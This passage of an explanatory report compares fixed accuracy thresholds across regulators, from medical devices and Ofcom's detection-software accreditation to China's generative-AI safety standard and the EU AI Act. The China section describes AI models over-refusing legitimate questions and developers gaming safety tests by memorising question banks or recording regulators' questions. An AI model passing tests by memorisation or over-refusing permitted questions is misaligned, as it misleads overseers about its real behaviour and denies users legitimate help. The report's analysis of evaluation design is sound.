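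Small losses can also add up. If reviewers accepted each new product with a sensitivity up to two points below its predicate's, a chain of five products could lower it from 87% to 77% without any of them failing a comparison. FDA's reviewers don't follow such a mechanical rule, and they can ask for more evidence. But unlike a comparison with the latest product, a fixed minimum would stop the decline at a known point.

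### What the meters have and most AI devices lack

Glucose meters were easy to check because the reference was a physical measurement. The American study's laboratory instrument was traceable to a reference material from NIST, so two laboratories that disagreed could find out which was wrong. The retinal trial relied mainly on expert readers, whose answers depended on what they were shown. A scan that measures retinal thickness found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, but the readers had spotted it in only six of them from photographs. When the researchers added the scan to the definition of sight-threatening disease, the same software's sensitivity for it fell from 97.4% to 92.2%.

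The samples were also comparable across products. ISO prescribes how many blood samples must fall in each glucose range, and the German institutes used portions of nearly the same swabs for every product. Makers of AI devices usually collect their own test cases, so two products with the same published sensitivity may have been tested on very different patients. A shared collection of images would help. It would never run out, whereas the German samples almost did, but it would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it. It would also favour products built for the camera that took the pictures, unless the testers photographed each patient with several cameras.

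Fixing the test samples doesn't help if they are the wrong ones, as the ten volunteers in the oximeter test show. The glucose standard specifies the range of blood sugar, the main thing that affects a meter's accuracy, but the oximeter standard set no requirement for skin tone. For an AI device, the factors to specify might include the camera, the hospital and the patient's other illnesses, and the maker may not know in advance which of these matters most.

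The retinal software is also harder and more expensive to retest than glucose meters. Researchers could buy 18 meters over the counter and test several on each volunteer in one visit. Retesting the software would require a licence, a compatible camera, hundreds of patients and a panel of expert readers, and the maker might update it before the results came out. Abràmoff and colleagues offer their trial data on reasonable request, so others can check the calculations, but the source code is not available.

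Screening for diabetic eye disease is probably the AI task best suited to a common pass mark. Several products now test for the same grade of disease, and expert reading centres have an established scale for it. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027. Guidance for this task could set a minimum sensitivity and specificity, specify how to count unusable pictures and require every product to be tested on the same patients.

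## Why has content moderation avoided fixed error rates?

People who test moderation software seldom have a reference standard as firm as a laboratory blood test. Two lawyers can disagree about whether a post incites hatred, and often only the platform has the data to count its mistakes. Most of the numbers that governments have set for platforms concern how fast a company deals with complaints, which is easier to measure.

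### Deadlines and what they miss

In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the European Commission, promising to review most valid complaints within 24 hours. Under the revised code of January 2025, companies commit to reviewing at least two-thirds of the notices they receive from certain expert organisations within 24 hours. Germany set legal deadlines in its Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and usually seven days to deal with other illegal ones. It repealed most of the act in 2024 to make way for EU rules.

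None of these rules limited the share of wrong decisions. A company that deleted every reported post without reading it would have met all the deadlines. The deadlines also didn't apply to illegal posts that nobody reported. The European Commission published the share of reported posts that companies removed, but that isn't an error rate, because some reported posts are lawful.

Even the number of complaints depended on how a company counted them. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for listing only some of the complaints it had received. Facebook had counted complaints made through a hard-to-find form for the German law, but left out many made through its ordinary reporting button. Such a choice can distort any figure calculated from the complaints. If a platform answers 95% of 1,000 complaints from the form in time, but only 60% of 99,000 from the button,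 it could report 95% by counting only the form, when the true figure is just over 60%.

Platforms also publish a *proactive rate*, the share of removed posts that the platform found before any user reported them. This rate can be very high even if the platform misses nearly all the posts it should remove. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts. The platform's software finds and removes 4,800 of them, and the platform removes another 200 after users report them. The proactive rate is 96%, but the platform has removed only 5% of the hateful posts. If users stopped reporting posts, the proactive rate would rise to 100%, although the platform would remove fewer posts.

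In internal documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, staff estimated that the company acted on only a few percent of hate speech, while its public reports gave a proactive rate above 90%. Facebook replied that a better measure was *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to violating posts, which it estimates from a random sample. Prevalence counts posts that the software missed and gives more weight to those that more people saw. But it leaves out lawful posts that the platform removed by mistake, so a company can lower it by deleting more of everything.

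### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that moderate content automatically to publish indicators of their software's accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language.

The Act sets no maximum error rate and no common test set, and companies can measure errors in different ways. Suppose a program removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 users appeal and win. A company that counts successful appeals would report an error rate of 2%. If it had asked staff to recheck a random sample of the removals, it would have found about 10%. Neither figure includes the illegal posts that the program missed. The European Commission has introduced standard templates for the reports, which make the figures easier to find. But two companies'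 figures still come from different posts and different reviewers.

The breakdown by language is probably more useful for comparisons within one company. If a platform measures errors the same way in every language and reports 3% for German and 12% for Maltese, that is a good reason to look at its Maltese moderation. The gap doesn't prove that the software is worse at Maltese, since the Maltese posts may be harder to judge.

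Google asked the UK regulator, Ofcom, to align its assessments with these reports. Ofcom replied that developers could submit the figures as evidence, but it did not adopt them as a common measure.

### Britain's "minimum standards of accuracy"

The UK came closer than the EU to setting an error rate. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can order an online service to use a particular program to detect terrorism content or child sexual abuse material. The order can cover public posts for both, but private messages only for child sexual abuse material. Ofcom or a body it appoints must first have accredited the program as meeting "minimum standards of accuracy". A government minister approves and publishes those standards after taking Ofcom's advice.

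The Act doesn't define accuracy. According to Ofcom, Parliament included accreditation to reduce the risk that software wrongly identifies lawful content as illegal. If a program mistakes someone's private family photographs for abuse, the false positive rate is the figure that matters most to them.

In its 2024 consultation *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse), the regulator Ofcom proposed an audit of every program, in which assessors would grade the developer's evidence without testing the program. Ofcom also asked whether to add a second stage, in which it or another body would test the programs that passed the audit. That stage would need a pass mark, either set in advance or benchmarked against other products.

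### Four reasons against a prescribed number

Ofcom gave 95% precision and 75% recall as an example of prescribed thresholds, and then argued against setting any.

Its first reason was that it would not yet know how a service would use the program. The Act lets a service combine accredited software with human moderators, and a service whose staff check every flag can tolerate more false alarms than one that deletes posts automatically. A threshold strict enough for automatic deletion could exclude a program that would work well with human review.

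Ofcom also thought it would have to set too many thresholds, because a suitable one would depend on the type of program, the type of illegal content and the setting. A participant at an Ofcom workshop pointed out that a high threshold designed to protect private messages might be excessive for a program that scans only public posts.

The third reason was that results depend on the test set, and Ofcom did not yet know how the programs would perform on the data it would use.

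Finally, nobody agreed on what level was acceptable. Many of the programs had never been through comparable tests, and the developers who answered Ofcom's questions disagreed even on whether to set minimum figures for their own products. Ofcom could set a minimum so high that no program would pass, leaving it unable to use its power, or so low that poor programs would pass.

The first reason is good, although it doesn't rule out a minimum for every use. The second is weaker than it looks, because Ofcom's benchmarking plan sorted programs into only ten categories, and Ofcom could have prescribed numbers for each. The third only shows that a standard should name the test set along with the number, and Ofcom's proposed tests would have used the same data for every program in a category. The fourth described the situation in 2024 fairly, but only comparable tests can change that situation.

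### How benchmarking would have worked

The ten categories pair each of two types of illegal content, terrorism and child abuse, with five types of data: images, video, text, web addresses and *hashes*. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file, which lets software recognise a known image without storing the image.

Within each category, Ofcom would calculate a threshold for each metric from the programs' own results. To pass, a program would have to reach the threshold for the F1 score, which gives equal weight to precision and recall, and for at least one other metric. The other metrics included precision, recall, the false positive rate and speed.

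Ofcom offered two ways to calculate the thresholds. Mechanism A would set each one at the 75th percentile, so that only about the best quarter of programs would reach it. Mechanism B would set it at 10% worse than the best result. In Ofcom's hypothetical example, seven programs had F1 scores from 56 to 75. Two of them reached the Mechanism A threshold of 74.4, and three reached the Mechanism B threshold of 67.7.

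These thresholds would then apply to the next group of applicants. Four of the programs in Ofcom's second example show what could happen:

| Program | F1 score | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Passes under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 75.1 | 81% | 70% | 8% | A and B |
| Kappa | 77.0 | 69% | 87% | 17% | A only |
| Iota | 68.3 | 90% | 55% | 5% | B only |
| Lambda | 67.9 | 75% | 62% | 13% | B only |

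With Mechanism B, Ofcom wanted programs to be strong in at least one area besides the F1 score. Kappa has the highest F1 score of the four but fails because it misses every other threshold, including recall by about one point. Lambda misses the thresholds for precision, recall and false positives but passes because it meets the one for speed. Ofcom accepted that some poor programs might get through, but a rule called a minimum standard of accuracy probably shouldn't let speed make up for errors.

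Both mechanisms also depend on who applies. If seven excellent programs applied in the first round, Mechanism A would still reject about five of them. If the best of seven poor programs had an F1 score of 50, Mechanism B would set the threshold at 45. Some people at Ofcom's workshop worried about this and argued that standards should be based on which outcomes are acceptable rather than on what emerging technology can do.

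The first applicants would not have known the thresholds in advance, because their own results would have determined them. Ofcom would then have updated the thresholds about every four years.

### Why Ofcom dropped the tests

In May 2026 Ofcom advised the government to rely on the audit alone. Ofcom can't compel developers to apply for accreditation, so it wanted to avoid cost and complexity that might put them off. It also wanted standards "no higher than is necessary", because it could not order a service to use an accredited program if none existed.

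The cost estimates come from Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), which the consultancy PUBLIC carried out.

| | Audit and independent tests | Audit only |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of setting up the scheme | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £233,000 to £1.8 million |
| Yearly cost afterwards | £340,000 to £1.1 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |

The tests would make the scheme about five times as expensive to set up and roughly twice as expensive to run. The cost ranges are wide because Ofcom had not yet decided how to organise the scheme, and PUBLIC had only seven survey responses about costs. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period. If the low estimates are paired with each other, and the high estimates likewise, the extra set-up cost would be between about £12,000 and £190,000 per applicant.

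Much of the extra money would go on storing and handling illegal material. Few organisations may lawfully hold images of child abuse, and a tester would need formal agreements with one of them, a secure place to run the software and strict control over who could enter it. The National Crime Agency also asked who would supply, check and store the images, but it thought that testing every program on the same real material could build trust in the results.

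Videntifier, a company that responded to the consultation, suggested a compromise for hash-matching programs. Developers would run their own tests, but on a standard database or on named industry databases. Ofcom rejected this because it could not easily tell whether a developer had run the test honestly or had processed the data to improve the result.

That problem applies even more to the audit, in which developers both choose the test data and run the test. Ofcom's consultation had cited research on contaminated tests and cherry-picked results, and had concluded that self-certification was unlikely to be robust. An independent assessor can notice when a report leaves something out, but will find it much harder to tell whether the figures in a thorough report are true.

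The audit covers whether the developer watches for declining performance, protects the program against people trying to evade it, and checks that updates haven't made it worse. A test on one day would reveal little about these, so Ofcom originally proposed the tests as an addition to the audit. Dropping them removed the only part of the scheme in which someone other than the developer would have measured the errors.

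Among other respondents, X wanted the assessment to include continuous evaluation on its own platform, and several campaign groups wanted it to cover the effect on human rights. Ofcom replied that both depend on which service would use the program, and that it doesn't know this at the accreditation stage.

### How the scoring works

The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, following Ofcom's advice. The draft that Ofcom had released in May has 16 objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Ofcom sets the questions for each objective separately, and assessors grade the developer's answer to each one:

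- 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence
- 1 point for evidence with notable limitations
- 0 points for missing evidence, or for evidence that appears misleading or inaccurate

The score for an objective is the number of points as a percentage of the maximum:

score = 100 × points received / (5 × number of questions)

The draft is stricter than the 2024 proposal, which would have let a program pass with no points at all for some objectives.

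| Minimum score out of 100 | 2024 proposal | May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | None | 80 |
| Each of the other 15 objectives | None | 40 |
| Each principle | 50 | 60 |
| Overall | 60 | 60 |

Suppose the performance metrics objective has five questions, each scored out of five. A developer who gets four fives and a zero has 20 points out of 25, or 80%, so the program just passes. The zero could be for an answer that appeared misleading. Three fives and two ones would score 68% and fail. For any other objective with five questions, two fives and three zeros would be enough to reach the required 40%, although the developer would need better scores elsewhere to reach 60% for the principle.

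The number of questions also affects how strict the pass mark of 80 is. With four questions, three fives and a one score 80, but three fives and a zero score 75. With three questions, only full marks pass, because two fives and a one score 73. Since the questions aren't part of the standards, Ofcom could make the pass mark easier or harder to reach by changing how many there are.

The overall minimum of 60 has no effect in the draft. The overall score is a weighted average of the scores for the four principles (30% each for technical performance, fairness and robustness, and 10% for maintainability), so if all four are at least 60, the average must be too. The overall minimum did matter in the 2024 proposal, where a program that scored 50 on every principle would have failed it.

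### A pass mark for evidence

These scores rate the quality of the evidence about a program. An 80 for performance metrics doesn't mean that the program finds 80% of illegal images. The draft also sets no maximum false positive rate.

A program that raises few false alarms could fail the audit because its small developer documented its tests badly, while one that raises many might pass because its developer documented that error rate thoroughly. Suppose the first program wrongly flags one lawful image in 10,000 and the second wrongly flags one in 100. On a service that carries 10 million lawful images a day, the first would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and the second about 100,000. If a moderator needed 30 seconds for each, checking the second program's false alarms would take more than 800 hours of work every day.

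B wouldn't pass automatically. The performance objective requires the results to show that the program can detect the illegal content, and the developer must have used them to decide that the program is suitable for its intended setting. An assessor could refuse full marks to a program that was clearly useless. But the draft sets no limit on errors, so two assessors could reach different decisions about B, and its developer would have no number to aim for or dispute.

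A program could also score 100 for fairness without any evidence about whether it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Some developers have no access to the data their program was trained on or the content it scans. If they have a good reason for being unable to provide evidence on bias or data processing, Ofcom can leave those two objectives out of the score. The fairness score then depends only on whether Ofcom and potential users can understand how the program reaches its decisions.

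Developers can fail an audit because of poor records, so failing one is weaker evidence of inaccuracy than failing a test of accuracy would be. Ofcom nevertheless says that if no program met the standards, this would probably indicate that none of the applicants had sufficiently accurate technology. In practice, people seem more likely to make the opposite mistake of trusting a program too much because it passed. Ofcom stresses that accreditation doesn't mean approval or endorsement, but PUBLIC found that potential applicants wanted commercial benefits such as greater credibility, and two child protection charities, the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, wanted a publicly recognised certificate. Customers who see that a program meets "minimum standards of accuracy" may well assume that somebody has measured its accuracy.

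### Judging deployment later

Ofcom's main defence is that accreditation only makes a program eligible for Ofcom to order a service to use it. Before issuing an order, Ofcom must get a report from an independent expert, warn the company and hear its objections. It must also decide that the order is necessary and proportionate. Among other things, it must consider how common the illegal material is on the service, how far the program might interfere with free expression, whether it might breach privacy law and whether something less intrusive would work. An order can last for up to three years, and Ofcom has to review compliance before it ends.

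Judging each service separately is a good answer to the complaint that accreditation ignores how a service will use the program. The same false positive rate can be tolerable on a small public forum and unacceptable on a private messaging service with millions of users. A judgement about one service can also take account of its human moderators and complaints procedure, which a general pass mark could not.

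This answer is weaker on error rates. Ofcom expects to look at evidence about false positives at the later stage and to consider whether independent testing on the service is appropriate. It doesn't promise any testing, and no pass mark applies at that stage either. If Ofcom decides against testing, a company might have to scan private messages with a program whose error rates only the developer has measured.

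Testing programs before choosing a service would also make it easier to decide later whether to require a program. Ofcom said in 2024 that results from the same data could inform such decisions. It could have published recall and false positive rates for every applicant without setting a pass mark, as NIST does for face recognition. Uncertainty about deployment therefore justifies delaying the choice of a pass mark, but not going without the measurements.

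### Whether there is a precedent

Ofcom describes its scheme as unique and says it knows of no other regulator that has tried to accredit programs for detecting terrorism or child abuse material, or to set minimum standards of accuracy for them. That may well be true, but other technologies have had minimum standards. FIDO certifies biometric products against fixed error rates, and Germany set a minimum sensitivity for COVID-19 tests. One respondent pointed Ofcom to NIST's face recognition evaluations, and Ofcom had commissioned research on 11 accreditation schemes in five industries.

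Those examples help more with some kinds of content than others. Whether a video glorifies terrorism or reports on it can depend on who posted it and why. Testers would first have to agree on the right answers, and a program could score badly because its answers on borderline cases differed from theirs. New images of child abuse raise a different difficulty, because a program may have to estimate whether the person shown is under 18.

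Programs that match hashes of known images are much more like fingerprint readers, because the tester knows whether a picture is a copy of one in the database. Testers could crop, compress or recolour the known images, count how many copies the program still recognises, and run it on millions of unrelated pictures to count false matches. They could do most of this without illegal material by filling the database with harmless photographs, although they would need to check that the results also held for illegal images. For this category, at least, Ofcom could have set a maximum false positive rate and a minimum recall, and tested for both for far less than the cost of a secure laboratory.

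## What does China's pass mark for generative AI require?

China has set numbers for material at least as hard to judge as the posts that concerned Ofcom. Its national standard for public chatbots and other generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets a 90% pass mark for safe answers, as well as figures for training data and for how often a model should refuse to answer.

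### A recommended standard with a compulsory procedure behind it

The T in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, or "recommended", so the standard isn't binding by itself. Its force comes from a separate duty to file with the government. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that rules from 2023 apply to AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. The Standardization Administration of China says the standard supports that filing. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed.

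A company applies through its provincial office. The Chinese-language *Compliance Filing Guide for Generative AI Services*, by Cui, Fan and colleagues, lists what the company must submit, including a report on its own safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions.

Officials then test the model themselves. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and reports that companies create test accounts for the provincial regulator. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may repeat this for a long time. The CAC doesn't publish what it asks at this stage, so outsiders don't know whether it applies the 90% figure, a stricter one or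 none.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had filed, according to MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025). Another 105 applications, which only call a model that someone else has filed, went through a separate local registration that year.

### The numbers

The first threshold applies to training data. A company must check a random sample from each source before and after collecting from it, and can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That phrase covers 29 of the standard's 31 risks. The other two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

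A source can be an entire website, so a site can pass even if part of it is bad. If nine-tenths of a site is clean news and the rest is a forum where 40% of posts are illegal or unhealthy, only 4% of the whole site is illegal or unhealthy, and the company may collect from it. The company must still filter what it collects, and the last two rows of the table are a check on that filtering.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
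|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, judged by people | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
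| Training data, judged by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90% pass mark applies to what the model produces before further processing, so a keyword filter in the finished product doesn't count towards it. If the filter works, users should see risky answers less often than the test result suggests. That may be one reason the pass mark is so low, but the standard doesn't explain how the committee chose it.

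The company normally builds the question banks itself and should update them at least once a month. People grade one sample of answers, and software grades the other using keywords and classification models, which are programs that sort text into categories. Under the standard, companies should also use classification models to filter training data. If a company uses the same model for both jobs, a kind of insult that the model doesn't recognise can enter the training data, reappear in the answers and pass the software grading, so only the human graders would catch it.

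The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that cover political content and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so in a bank of 2,000 the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. If those are easy questions that its model always answers safely, the model needs to answer only about 82% of the required questions safely to reach 90% overall.

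A single total can also hide complete failure on one risk. If 20 of 2,000 questions cover personal information, a chatbot that leaks private details on all 20 would lose about one percentage point.

### What changed from the 2024 version

The standard grew out of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, also oversaw the 2025 text. The main percentages and question bank sizes are the same in both versions, but their status has changed.

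In 2024 the refusal rates and sample sizes were requirements in the main text, while the bank sizes were recommendations. In 2025 the main text keeps the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers, but the bank sizes, sample sizes and both refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text still requires companies to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but it sets no limit on how often a model may get this wrong. The formal requirements are therefore looser, although companies would notice little difference if the regulator used the appendix as its checklist.

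Other changes suggest a stricter test. Under the 2024 version, a company that missed a requirement could explain why and set out a plan to meet it, and its report would conclude that it had "partially" met the requirements. The 2025 appendix allows only "compliant" or "non-compliant" for each item.

TC260 also let companies assess themselves or hire an outside agency. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters had to sign any self-assessment report. The new text has no such rule. In the 2024 version, TC260 also asked companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but it set no test for these risks. The new text drops that passage.

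### How the two refusal tests work together

A model that refuses every question passes the first refusal test, which uses 300 forbidden questions, but fails the second, which allows at most 15 refusals on 300 legitimate questions. A model that answers every question fails the first test and passes the second.

The legitimate questions in the second bank have to cover sensitive subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary heroes, as well as gender and health. So a developer can't pass by blocking every question that mentions politics.

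Training on the banks can defeat both tests at once. Suppose a model refuses 80% of forbidden questions and 12% of legitimate ones, so it fails both. Its developer then trains it to give the right response to all 1,000 questions in the two banks. In the extreme case, it memorises them and learns nothing else:

| Model | Refuses forbidden questions | Refuses legitimate questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
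| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | Fails |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | Fails |
| Before training on the banks | 80% | 12% | Fails |
| After training, on the same banks | 100% | 0% | Passes |
| After training, on new questions | 80% | 12% | Fails |

The last row is a worst case, because real training would probably also improve the answers to new questions. But the test can't show whether a model has learned the rule or only memorized the list.

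Monthly updates help only if enough questions change, and the standard doesn't say how many should. If the developer replaces 50 of the 500 questions in each bank, the memorising model will on average refuse 98% of the forbidden questions and 1.2% of the legitimate ones. Its expected refusal rate on forbidden questions would fall below 95% only if more than a quarter of them were new.

The standard also doesn't define what counts as a refusal. Pan and Xu describe a Chinese model that, when asked about internet censorship, replied that the government manages the internet lawfully but didn't mention the blocking system known as the Great Firewall. A grader could count that as an answer or as a polite refusal, and a developer that grades its own model can choose whichever helps it pass.

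### Improving the model on test questions

The Standardization Administration of China's list of measures a company may take during training includes building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to "optimize the model", and testing again. This is ordinary engineering practice, and a developer who finds that a model gives out home addresses should fix the problem and check the fix.

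The standard has different names for the question bank used in training and the one used in the assessment, but it doesn't require them to contain different questions. A company could use one bank for both without breaking any rule in the text, and the result would then be little evidence of how the model handles new questions.

The regulator's own tests are the main safeguard, since they may use questions the company has never seen. They probably become less effective with each round. The company created the test accounts, so it may be able to record the officials' questions and train the model on them before the next round.

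Another reason for caution is that 23 of the 41 drafting organisations are companies, by a count of the names. These companies, which include DeepSeek, had an interest in a test they could run themselves. The other drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Nothing in the text shows that the companies lowered a number, and the 90% threshold was already in place in 2024, when DeepSeek was not among the drafters.

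### Coaching for the test

ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* names Baidu, NetEase and RealAI among the companies that sell safety testing and compliance services. All three helped draft the standard, which Baidu also has to meet.

According to telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, the *Wall Street Journal* has described specialised agencies that, like exam tutors, help companies train their chatbots for the government's test. Telecomlive's summary describes a 2,000-question exam, but 2,000 is only the minimum size of the question bank. ChinaTalk, citing the *Journal*, puts the database behind the tests at 20,000 to 70,000 questions, which would be much harder to memorise.

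ChinaTalk's writer contacted sellers on the shopping site Taobao, posing as a student start-up that had adapted an Alibaba model. The sellers quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a full filing. One offered to write the documents in 15 working days and refund the fee if the regulator rejected them, but left the work on the model to the customer. At least some sellers therefore provide paperwork and knowledge of the procedure rather than higher scores.

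Local governments pay for coaching too. In late 2025 Shanghai's Xuhui district invited bids for a contract worth up to 1.25 million yuan, in a tender titled *Xuhui District Large Model Filing and Registration Consulting and Algorithm Safety Testing Services* (2025). The winner must give local companies at least 40 coaching sessions on filing and run at least 15 safety tests, with advice on fixing any problems the tests find. The district also offers companies rewards of up to 5 million yuan each for completed filings and registrations, according to Cui and colleagues.

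Coaching makes a product safer when the tutor finds a real weakness and gets the developer to fix it, so it isn't necessarily gaming. Distinguishing such improvements from gaming would require testing coached models on questions that neither the tutor nor the developer had seen. None of these accounts includes such a test. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders also can't calculate how many applicants pass on the first attempt.

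### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. The table shows the share of Chinese-language questions that each model refused to answer.

| Model | Year tested | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36% |
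| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate responses about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Censorship rules could explain why Chinese models refuse more often, but so could training on censored Chinese text or weaker capabilities. When Pan and Xu tested these alternatives, they found that asking in English instead of Chinese changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese to an American model did. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, about matters that the Chinese government allows people to discuss. A model that was weak or lacked data on China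 should have struggled with those questions too.

The researchers caution that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. Training data can also affect a model's answers. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers further trained Llama 2, an American model, on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The resulting model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

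The study provides even less evidence about GB/T 45654-2025 in particular. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, before the 2024 version came out, so neither version can explain how those three behave. The two refusal tests reward models that refuse forbidden questions and answer milder ones, but Chinese companies were evidently building such models before anyone published the percentages.

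### The case for the method

The standard gives developers a definite target, which the EU's AI Act and Britain's audit of detection software lack. People have to judge about 1,600 answers across the first test and the two refusal tests, which takes about 27 hours at one minute each. The standard tells companies to repeat their safety assessment after important updates. The checking is quick enough for them to do so, but it is unclear how many will. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research group that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts how far the stricter measures can be enforced when competition is fierce and models change so fast.

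Its best feature is the limit on refusing legitimate questions. A developer who fears punishment for one bad answer has a strong reason to make a model refuse too much. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions near it praise Mao Zedong. The regulator, the CAC, seems to take the problem seriously. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a press report in which people who help companies through the tests say the CAC had limited how many questions a model may decline.

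The same method would work for subjects other than politics. A tester elsewhere could fill the first bank with requests for help making nerve gas and the second with ordinary chemistry homework. The two percentages would then show whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests without also refusing homework questions.

In China, the forbidden questions include ones about the killings in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and a model scores well on these by withholding the truth. The 90% pass mark combines this with goals that most countries share, such as protecting privacy and preventing discrimination, so a high score doesn't measure safety in the usual sense. A secret question bank would make the result more trustworthy but also the censorship more thorough. A Chinese user who wants to know what happened in 1989 may be better off with a model that has only memorised the test, because it may still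 answer questions that the test doesn't include.

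## What happens when developers choose their own thresholds?

Chinese AI companies may write their own test questions, but the state sets the 90% threshold they have to reach. The EU and California let the developer choose even the number. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, such as software that marks exams or detects skin cancer, and the maker decides what that level is. Companies that build the most capable models also decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection.

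### What Article 15 asks for

Under Article 15 of the Act, a high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life, and its maker must declare in the instructions for use how accurate it is and which metrics were used, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Under Recital 74 in the Act's preamble, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that the maker's technical documentation must give the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people. National authorities will be able to fine makers up to €15 million for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

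A declared level is a threshold that the maker sets for its own product, and the choice of metric can change it a great deal. Suppose a program marks 1,000 school essays. It gives the same grade as an experienced teacher on 700, is one grade off on 220 and is further off on 80. Its maker could truthfully declare an accuracy of 70%, counting only exact matches, or 92%, counting every mark within one grade. If it declares 92%, and the maker of a rival program that matches the teacher exactly on 760 essays declares 76%, a school that compares only the declared figures may well buy the worse program.

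The declaration is still useful, because the school can have teachers mark a sample of essays and check whether the program performs as well as its maker declared. But this check only discourages exaggeration. A maker who measures 70% and declares 60% is fairly safe from complaints, and loses few sales if its competitors are just as cautious. Article 15 limits how low the declared level can go only through the word "appropriate".

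### Why the law has no number

EU product laws usually leave technical figures to others. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission traces this practice to 1985, when the EU began to restrict such laws to "essential requirements" and leave the details to European standards. An essential requirement describes the result a product must achieve or the risk it must avoid. The law then doesn't become outdated whenever the technology changes, and engineers can revise a standard without going back to parliament.

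Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say the approach has worked in many traditional industries, but they also cite EU guidance that authorities should be able to judge a product even when no standard exists. It is much harder for an inspector to judge a product against the word "appropriate" than against, say, a rule that a lift mustn't fall when a cable breaks.

The job of making the word more precise went to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks them for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, which it defines as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. The accuracy standard should ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, but the specific duties it should place on makers are procedural. It should require them to "select, declare, and reliably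 measure" their metrics and levels and check that these work, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Under the request, the standards should include, where justified, tools and metrics for measuring particular kinds of system "against suitably defined levels". The committee could therefore set a minimum recall for software that reads chest X-rays, for example, if its members could agree on one.

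Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues don't expect this to happen. Existing international standards on software testing and machine learning also focus on procedure, and the researchers expect no firmer guidance from two planned documents on computer vision and language tasks. The *Article 15* checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, already treats the suitability of a system's accuracy thresholds as a matter of judgement that needs a "contextual assessment" rather than a yes or no.

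The European Commission has limited power to require a number. It can refuse to list a standard in the Official Journal if the standard doesn't satisfy the Act or the request. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies both. A purely procedural standard has a good chance of doing so.

### A late standard under a new number

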